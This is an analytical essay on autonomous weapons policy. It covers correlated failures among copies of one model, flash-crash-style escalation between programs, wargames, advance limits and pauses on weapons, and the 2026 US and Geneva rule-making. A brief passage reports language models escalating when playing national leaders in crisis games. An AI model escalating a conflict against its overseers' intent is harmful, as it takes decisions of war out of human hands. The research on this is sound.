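Suppose a hundred people each control one drone, and each independently has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on any mission. On average, they make one wrong attack per mission. Now suppose a hundred copies of one model control the drones instead, and on 1% of missions they meet conditions that make every copy attack the wrong target. The average is still one wrong attack per mission, but the risk of a disaster is much higher because all hundred wrong attacks happen on the same mission.

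| | Average wrong attacks per mission | Chance of at least one | Chance of 25 or more | Chance of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent operators | 1 | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 100 copies of one model | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four unrelated models, 25 copies of each | 1 | 4% | 4% | 1 in 100 million |

If each of a hundred human operators independently has a 1% chance of erring on a mission, the chance that they all err on the same mission is 0.01 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is too small to matter. If a hundred autonomous weapons run copies of the same software and all err together, that chance is 1%, and after 69 missions the chance of at least one mass failure is about 50%. Both forces average one error per mission, so an army that counted only the average would think them equally safe.

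Scharre therefore wants armed forces to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type operating at the same time could do. A hundred copies of the faulty weapon that fires eight rounds in 70 seconds would make 800 wrong engagements in that time. If their supervisors needed 45 seconds to stop them, they would still make 500.

Real forces fall between the first two rows of the table. Copies of a model err together only if they meet the same trigger. If the model mistakes school buses for tanks, only the drones that see a school bus will make that error. But snow, a bad update or a particular date could affect them all. People's errors aren't fully independent either. Any number of reviewers could have approved the school in Minab as a target from the same outdated database entry. If a tenth of the operators' errors came from a shared cause such as a wrong map, all hundred operators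 would err together on one mission in a thousand. Scharre's point that different people make different mistakes is true of misjudgements on the spot, but less so of errors caused by bad information from headquarters.

The 1% also covers only accidents. An enemy who discovers what triggers the failure can wait to use it until the first morning of an offensive, when every drone is in the air.

Using several models makes failures more frequent but smaller, and most commanders would probably accept that trade. But the bottom row of the table assumes that the four models have nothing in common, which isn't true if engineers retrained all four from the same public model.

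A mass failure is also harder to explain to the other side than a single one, because a hundred drones attacking at once would look more deliberate. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that governments struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States insisted that it was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate.

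### Software that reacts to other software

In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs had been reacting to each other for weeks, as Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers stepped in.

Something similar could happen with patrols. Two countries keep drones near a disputed border, and each has programmed its force to keep a fixed ratio to the number of drones it sees on the other side. Country A sends *a* drones for each of B's, and country B sends *b* drones for each of A's. The numbers grow without limit, at least until somebody runs out of drones, if

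a × b > 1

If each country wants a quarter more drones than the other, *a* and *b* are both 1.25. Starting from ten drones, the patrols pass 100 after 11 adjustments. If B instead wants only three drones for every four of A's, *b* is 0.75, the product of *a* and *b* is about 0.94, and the patrols shrink. Country A's rule is the same in both cases, so its engineers can't learn whether the rule is safe by testing it alone. They would also need to know *b*, which is set in B's software.

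Real software would have many more rules than this, and Country B would keep them secret and change them. Country A could test its drones against copies of themselves, but the Go program KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself and still lost to an opponent with an unfamiliar style.

Both sides could reduce the risk of an accident by behaving predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behavior, for example by using a decoy to lure Country A's drones across a neutral country's border. Country A could make its drones' movements more random to prevent this. That would make it harder for Country B's software to tell a harmless turn from the start of an attack, which could make an accident more likely.

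### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of their summary. Much of the summary concerns the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

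Investors were already nervous that day about Greek debt. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2.32 p.m., a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made a sale of at least this size before, using people as well as several programs, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

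The rule worked badly because a high volume of trading doesn't always mean there are many buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon tried to sell them, found few other buyers and began trading them back and forth among themselves. These trades raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, and the price fell 1.7%.

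At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise, even though the selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m. According to the regulators, the pause gave other traders time to reconsider, and more of them offered to buy.

A pause that applied to everyone seems to have helped that afternoon, but firms' separate pauses made the shortage of buyers worse. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved too far, and some then withdrew from the market altogether. This left so few buyers and sellers for some shares that they sold for a penny, or for $100,000. The exchanges and the regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

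People still disagree about the causes. The fund company Waddell & Reed, widely identified as the seller, said that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed by placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that his had caused the crash, because they were too far from the current price, and orders that far away were found to have little or no effect on later prices. They agreed with the regulators that a nervous market and one badly executed sale were enough to cause it.

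They are less sure what caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that follows the same index arrived later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so the pause, the labels or both may have reassured traders. CME Group (2010) credits the pause, but it owns the exchange and had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked.

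### The argument that a crisis could escalate in seconds

Some specialists worry about a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions among the risks people see in military AI. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, describe how one might start.

Suppose two hostile countries have deployed swarms close to each other during a crisis. Each side fears that its swarm will be destroyed if it waits, so its software has a split second to evade an attack or hit back. One swarm's camera picks up sunlight glinting off metal, and its software mistakes the glint for a rocket's flame and counter-attacks. The other swarm is now under real attack and responds. Neither government has decided to fight, but both have losses to explain and may believe that the other side fired first.

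During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one from a training tape loaded into a warning system by mistake. People had time to check the warnings, since ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Altmann and Sauer fear that armed forces will give up such checks to gain speed. They add that small drones could damage the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on, so even a conventional clash could make nuclear-armed leaders nervous.

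Altmann and Sauer argue that this is not just theoretical, because the textbook and the flash crash show that programs already drive each other to extremes. But these examples only show that it can happen between trading programs. For this kind of interaction to start a war, both governments would have to put armed swarms within range of each other in a crisis and let them counter-attack without human approval. That is possible, especially if each expects the other to do so, but it would be a reckless decision that people would have to make beforehand. Altmann and Sauer accept that it wouldn't happen if only one side had autonomous weapons.

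They also say that circuit breakers set up by the authorities stopped the flash crash, but the safeguard that triggered belonged to one exchange. The official market-wide circuit breakers were in place, but the crash didn't reach their limits, which matters a little for the argument.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tried out some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The wargame was set in a future East Asian conflict between China and the United States with its allies, including Japan. Both sides had many autonomous systems, and players could change the systems' level of autonomy. Junichi Fukuda recounts the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

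The American and Japanese players held a naval exercise with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet and declared victory when the fleet withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

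RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses this term for crossing a line that one side considers harmless and the other considers important. The term fits the attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft well, since China may have seen little risk in attacks that killed nobody. Fukuda's account of the game puts more weight on misunderstanding and on players' willingness to attack machines than on speed. None of the moves he describes clearly went wrong because someone had too little time to think.

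RAND also found that escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, because people could hesitate and the losses were easier to bear. The allies mostly fought this way. China let machines make more of the decisions but had more people in the line of fire, which RAND thought was the most dangerous combination. The drawback of the safer approach was that it left the initiative to China.

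The players used autonomy settings to show resolve, but an enemy can respond to that signal only if he knows about it. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one can look identical from the outside. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

A game like this can help find ways a crisis could go wrong, but it can't show how likely they are. Other players might have ignored the destroyer or let the submarine go. One game also can't show whether the same people would have escalated as far with ordinary ships and aircraft. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

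### Later games

Most later games have tested something slightly different. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They studied how well companies of American and Russian forces fought, not whether the fighting spread. CSIS ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival's AI. This design isolates a cause better than a single game does, but it tests the effect of players' knowledge rather than of two weapons reacting to each other.

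*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models playing the same roles in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the scenario, a new American autonomous weapon in the Taiwan Strait misfires in automatic mode and causes Chinese casualties. The organisers scripted the accident, so the game tests how players respond to one but provides no evidence of how often one would happen.

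Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. A September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks suggests that models in an earlier experiment may have escalated because of the game's objectives rather than their own tendencies. The essay's own games gave the players no set goals and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. But these games covered only three cases with a few runs each, and by the essay's own account the results don't show which explanation is right. The risk from a model that advises a president also differs from the risk of two swarms fighting before the president hears about it.

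### How far the comparison with markets holds

A drone with one warhead can attack only once, whereas traders can buy and sell the same contract repeatedly. Two swarms of a hundred such drones could make at most 200 attacks, so a runaway fight between them would end unless someone sent more drones. Those 200 attacks could still sink a ship and kill hundreds of people.

Distance also slows escalation. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second needs about 17 minutes to cover 30 kilometres, which may be long enough to call it back. A missile at 900 metres a second needs 33 seconds. An Atlantic Council wargame on a conflict over Taiwan examined long-range autonomous underwater vehicles, which are much slower than aerial drones but also harder to communicate with. Their operators might have hours to reverse a decision but no quick way to send the new order. The danger of escalation within seconds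 is therefore mostly limited to forces already within range of each other, as in Altmann and Sauer's example.

Even then, somebody usually has to decide whether a clash becomes a war. In 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. According to The Forge, President Trump ordered a strike but called it off less than an hour beforehand, and the United States carried out cyberattacks instead. In wargames and surveys, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that people retaliated less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. This suggests that leaders could find it easier to stop a fight between machines than one between pilots.

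Leaders can also choose to escalate. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then attacked the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the attack, and Israel responded with strikes near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. According to The Forge, using a drone led Iran to take a risk it wouldn't have taken with a pilot, but people chose each step after that. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in predictions that military AI will transform deterrence. Cases like this support some scepticism, because they show that governments can get into a spiral of retaliation without autonomous weapons.

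Two armies would be harder to stop than the market was, because no authority can make both pause. If the five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked, it was because every trader had to obey the same exchange. If only one side pauses its swarm, the other may destroy it, much as the market fell further when some firms stopped trading on their own. Leaders can telephone each other, or an outside power can press both sides to stop, as Russia did in 2018, but only after the first losses. Nobody can undo the attacks afterwards, whereas the exchanges cancelled the worst trades.

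None of these works documents a case in which opposing autonomous weapons escalated a conflict by reacting to each other. The Forge looked for real examples of escalation, but its cases involve remotely controlled drones, or automation on one side with people making the decisions. The lack of a case is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because such an escalation requires large autonomous forces on both sides. Neither the United States nor China had deployed such forces when Fukuda wrote about RAND's game in 2020.

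## Can limits set in advance replace control in the moment?

When nobody can pause two swarms that are about to fight, any control their commanders have must come from decisions made before launch. The three views differ on how much those decisions can achieve. Scharre thinks people need to be able to correct a weapon as well as instruct it, since they can't foresee every way it will fail. American officials think a commander can keep control by choosing the right limits for a weapon that reliably stays within them. Those who stress training and design would say control depends on the limits and on how well the commander understood the weapon when he chose them.

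*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes three ways for people to keep control of a weapon. They can restrict the weapon itself, for example by limiting its targets and where and how long it operates, and give it a way to shut down. They can control its surroundings by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise it and step in when necessary. Only supervision needs someone to watch the weapon while it operates, so a commander who expects to lose the radio link has to rely on the other two.

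### What each limit can and can't contain

Most of the limits below appear in the *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that meets in Geneva. The required pause comes from an American proposal.

| Limit | Failure it contains | Failure it misses | Cost in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Attacks on kinds of object that nobody meant to include | The software mistakes a bus for a tank | The enemy can move troops in ordinary lorries |
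| Area | The weapon wanders off or follows a target across a border | Mistakes inside the area, or false navigation signals | Targets can escape by crossing the line |
| Duration | The weapon attacks long after anyone last checked the area | Mistakes in the first few minutes | The weapon may give up just before the enemy arrives |
| Number of engagements | The same fault causes one wrong attack after another | The first mistake | The weapon stops firing during a large attack |
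| Self-deactivation | A lost weapon stays dangerous | Mistakes before it shuts down, or a switch that fails | If losing the link triggers it, the enemy can disable the weapon by jamming |
| Stop command | Any error that a person notices in time | Very fast errors, and all errors while the enemy jams the link | Radio signals can give away a unit's position |
| Required pause | A mistake that is obvious on the screen | A mistake in the data behind the screen | The target may escape or shoot first |

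A limit on targets works best for objects that remain legitimate targets whatever the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a target when an army uses it to carry soldiers, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon detects it. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender.

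These restrictions still depend on the weapon correctly identifying what its sensors detect. Limits on how long the weapon can operate and how many shots it can fire are more robust, because they stop it whatever caused the mistake.

A time limit helps because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose a civilian car uses a road once every two hours on average, at random times, and the commander has just seen that the road is empty. The chance that at least one car appears while a weapon searches for t hours is

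1 − e^(−t/2)

This is 12% for a search of 15 minutes, 63% for two hours and 99% for nine hours, the flight time that the Harpy's manufacturer advertises. A time limit also reduces the area the weapon can reach. A drone flying at 30 metres a second can travel 18 kilometres in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. Halving the time cuts the area to a quarter.

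A limit on the number of engagements can be added to the formula for a faulty weapon that fires without waiting for approval. If K is the limit, M the number of rounds, T the corrective time and s the time between shots, then

wrong engagements = the smallest of K, M and ⌊T/s⌋ + 1

With a limit of two, the eight-round weapon in the earlier example makes two mistakes instead of eight when it has no link, and a hundred such weapons make 200 instead of 800. An army could get the same result by loading only two rounds, a limit that no software error can override. But if six real missiles attack a ship whose gun may engage only two, at least four get past the gun unless somebody can quickly raise the limit.

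Governments have already written a limit of this kind into law for mines. Under rules agreed in 1996, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must be designed so that at least nine in ten destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could leave about ten working ones after four months. The rule makes old minefields much safer but does not protect people who step on a mine in the first week.

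Stop commands have a different weakness. They must reach the machine and take effect before it does any damage. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it during a US Navy test, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with knowledge of the matter blamed a combination of software failures and human error for this accident and a later collision between two drone boats.

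The accident with the unmanned boat shows how little time a supervisor may have when the machine is only a rope's length away. Limits on targets, area or duration probably wouldn't have helped either, because the boat had no target and was where its crew wanted it. Physically disconnecting the engine before the tow might have helped. The accident isn't evidence of how well such machines choose targets, since the boat wasn't attacking anyone.

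Even limits that work perfectly can't reflect events after launch. If a drone takes off with permission to attack for 20 minutes and two governments agree on a ceasefire ten minutes later, the drone can attack during the ceasefire while still following its instructions. A five-minute limit would prevent this, but someone would then have to launch a new drone or renew the old one's permission every five minutes. Shorter limits are therefore closer to control in the moment, but they require more people and working radio links.

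### Instructions for a time when nobody can decide

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons. It is similar to an advance care directive, which tells doctors what treatment a person would want if they became too ill to decide. The control directive would be an explicit contract, prepared without time pressure, about what a machine may do later when people can't follow events closely enough to decide.

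Devitt describes three situations in which people struggle to supervise machines in the moment. A machine can act too fast for people, as in defence against missiles or cyber attacks. It can also act too slowly for anyone to watch attentively for long, as when an underwater vehicle crosses the deep ocean at a few knots. A swarm may contain too many machines for anyone to follow at once.

Before signing a directive, the people responsible would work with the machines during development, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down simulations of fast systems so officers could go through each decision, and speed up those of slow systems so officers could follow a long voyage as a series of events. For swarms, they would run many simulated missions and show officers how the results varied. Investigators could later compare what a machine did with what the directive allowed.

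This demands more than giving officers a list of settings to approve. In Devitt's account, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free to make it, knew enough and could reasonably foresee the consequences. An officer who signs a directive for a weapon he doesn't understand doesn't meet those conditions. Signing also wouldn't make him morally responsible for a failure that nobody could have foreseen, although a court might still consider whether he was legally liable.

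One objection to setting limits in advance is that battles rarely go as planned. Moltke distrusted any plan that extended beyond the first encounter with the enemy, and a directive has to cover the period after that encounter. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns, and accepts that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly.

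Limits set on a weapon in advance can be compared to a patient's advance refusal of treatment. If a patient has refused a breathing machine and then has a severe allergic reaction from which she would recover within a day, her doctor can ask her family whether she meant to rule out treatment in a case like this. If a weapon encounters a situation its commander didn't foresee and its link is down, the commander can't clarify what he meant. A patient also makes decisions about her own body, whereas a commander's limits affect people under the weapon's flight path who haven't agreed to them.

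Commanders could program the weapon to hold fire whenever it encounters something their directive doesn't cover. That would suit a drone looking for tanks better than a ship under missile attack, but the ship's crew has fewer situations to foresee. Advance directives therefore seem most useful for narrow tasks in places commanders know well, and least useful for long searches over land, where commanders may need them most.

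An army could have officers write a directive and then test it in exercises full of surprises, such as a refugee column or an enemy unit that has just surrendered. If the officers would have refused many of the attacks that their directive allowed, they hadn't foreseen enough when they wrote it.

### Would five seconds help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) instead proposes to guarantee some time for a decision by requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack. Its paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* applies the rule to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles when there is no urgent need to fire. The rule would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, such as C-RAM and the systems that protect tanks from rockets.

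ARI based its lower bound of five seconds on research on drivers who take back control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a basic picture of the traffic. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less, so ARI chose a value in the middle. These studies are a reasonable starting point, but a driver can see the road directly, while an officer looking at a targeting screen sees a conclusion that software has drawn from satellite images and radio signals. The officer may have to find the original data to check it.

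ARI's own example has this problem. A naval officer sees a recommendation, rated at 94% confidence, to attack a boat, and has no time to ask whether the radio signal came from the vessel in the picture. With five seconds, she could think of the question but would hardly have time to get an answer.

ARI bases its upper bound on research which found that soldiers identified friend and foe less well when position information was about ten seconds old, and it concludes that longer waits can do real harm. But those soldiers were looking at old data, whereas an officer who waits ten seconds can watch a screen that keeps updating. The research is a good argument for fast data links, but it provides little evidence about how long a person should think.

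The third piece of evidence is the Tornado accident. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile hitting it, but by the British inquiry's account, the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had many times the proposed minimum of five seconds and still made the wrong decision. ARI acknowledges that a delay of that length might not have prevented the accident and claims only that a delay can make a solution possible.

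If software recommends 20 targets at once and a single pause of the proposed five seconds covers them all, the officer has a quarter of a second for each. Giving each target five seconds would take 100 seconds. If the weapon fires unless the officer objects before the pause ends, an officer who is distracted for those five seconds has in effect approved the attack.

ARI wants the minimum to be short because it worries that an enemy without such a rule could act faster. The five-second trading pause during the flash crash applied to every trader in that market, while an American law would delay only American weapons. Still, five seconds matters little in an attack that isn't urgent. The rule might be worth having just because it would stop an officer from approving a target the moment it appears, but the delay shouldn't count as evidence that anyone has checked the target.

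### The American rules

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without clearly defining them, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. ARI argues that an operator who merely glances at a recommendation could meet this standard, and so could a weapon that needs no approval. The vagueness is useful because a ship's gun and a drone over a town call for different amounts of judgment, but it also makes it hard to show that a commander has broken the rule.

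The directive is more specific about how the Pentagon acquires weapons. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases are generally exempt. Officials can decide during these reviews which limits a weapon must have, so the reviews are probably the best opportunity to add a timer or a cap on engagements before changes become expensive.

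A 2026 order called for an update of the directive, but it is unclear whether it led to one. In July, Tan was still arguing that the definitions needed updating. A Senate committee had meanwhile based its own rules on the 2023 version. Those rules would be harder for a defence secretary to change because they would be law.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an operation, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets and give the people in charge enough data to monitor them. The draft would ban autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a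 nuclear weapon.

It is unclear how the supervision requirement would apply to a weapon that has lost its link. If a built-in timer counts as a way to end an operation, an army could still use a drone that finishes its attack under jamming. If someone must be able to send a command, the army could use such a drone only where it expected the link to hold, which would remove much of the reason for having one. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it presumably doesn't intend to rule out such drones.

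The draft's most useful provision may be a less prominent one, which would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Scharre could give no failure rates for autonomous weapons, and the US Army apparently learned the wrong lesson from Patriot's near misses in 1991. Good records could help with both problems if units report honestly. The draft would also have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to that office's budget. The office would struggle to do this properly, because ruling out even a modest failure rate takes many trials.

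The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A command of this type needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

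The memo describes the command's mission as quickly building and sustaining affordable unmanned systems that can fight for long periods at a lower cost than the enemy's. That mission doesn't include setting limits, though a single command could do that well. It could teach every unit the same rules for areas and time limits, and spread the lessons of an accident faster than separate services would. But it could also give every unit the same software and the same mistaken assumptions. The command's deadlines could leave less time for testing, but it is too early to know.

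### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block them. On the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the group of government experts adopted a report listing elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons.

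According to the ICRC, a July draft of the report prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts removed all four terms from the final version. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate also complained that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

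Part of the idea survived. Presenting the report at a preparatory meeting, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript). The day before the report's adoption, he had explained that the text would require only that understanding be possible, because it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands a weapon (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)).

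Requiring commanders to understand a weapon is a weaker standard than requiring them to predict what it will do, since a commander can understand a drone's firing threshold without being able to predict what it will attack. If governments want to rely on limits set in advance, they will need some test of whether commanders can foresee what a weapon will do within those limits.

The report's wording on intervention is also cautious. It states that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but governments interpret this differently. In a statement the United Nations recorded on the final day, Türkiye said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" during every phase of a weapon's use. It added that weapons may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand. Russia accepts the need for human control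 but wants each state to choose its own methods. Under these interpretations, an army could satisfy the rules entirely through decisions made before launch.

The experts made some progress on what counts as choosing a target. The chair said a "specific group of targets" means one that people have picked, such as a particular formation. A weapon that selects its own targets from a general class, such as all tanks, fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon. This distinction helps with Tan's example of the scattered tanks, but it remains unclear whether tanks that have driven off in different directions still belong to the chosen formation.

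In November, the states met at the treaty's review conference to decide what to do with the report. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

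The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts can now draft an agreement rather than just discuss its elements, but the states have not promised to make it binding. The ICRC still calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the experts could still restore the missing language on predictability if no state objects.
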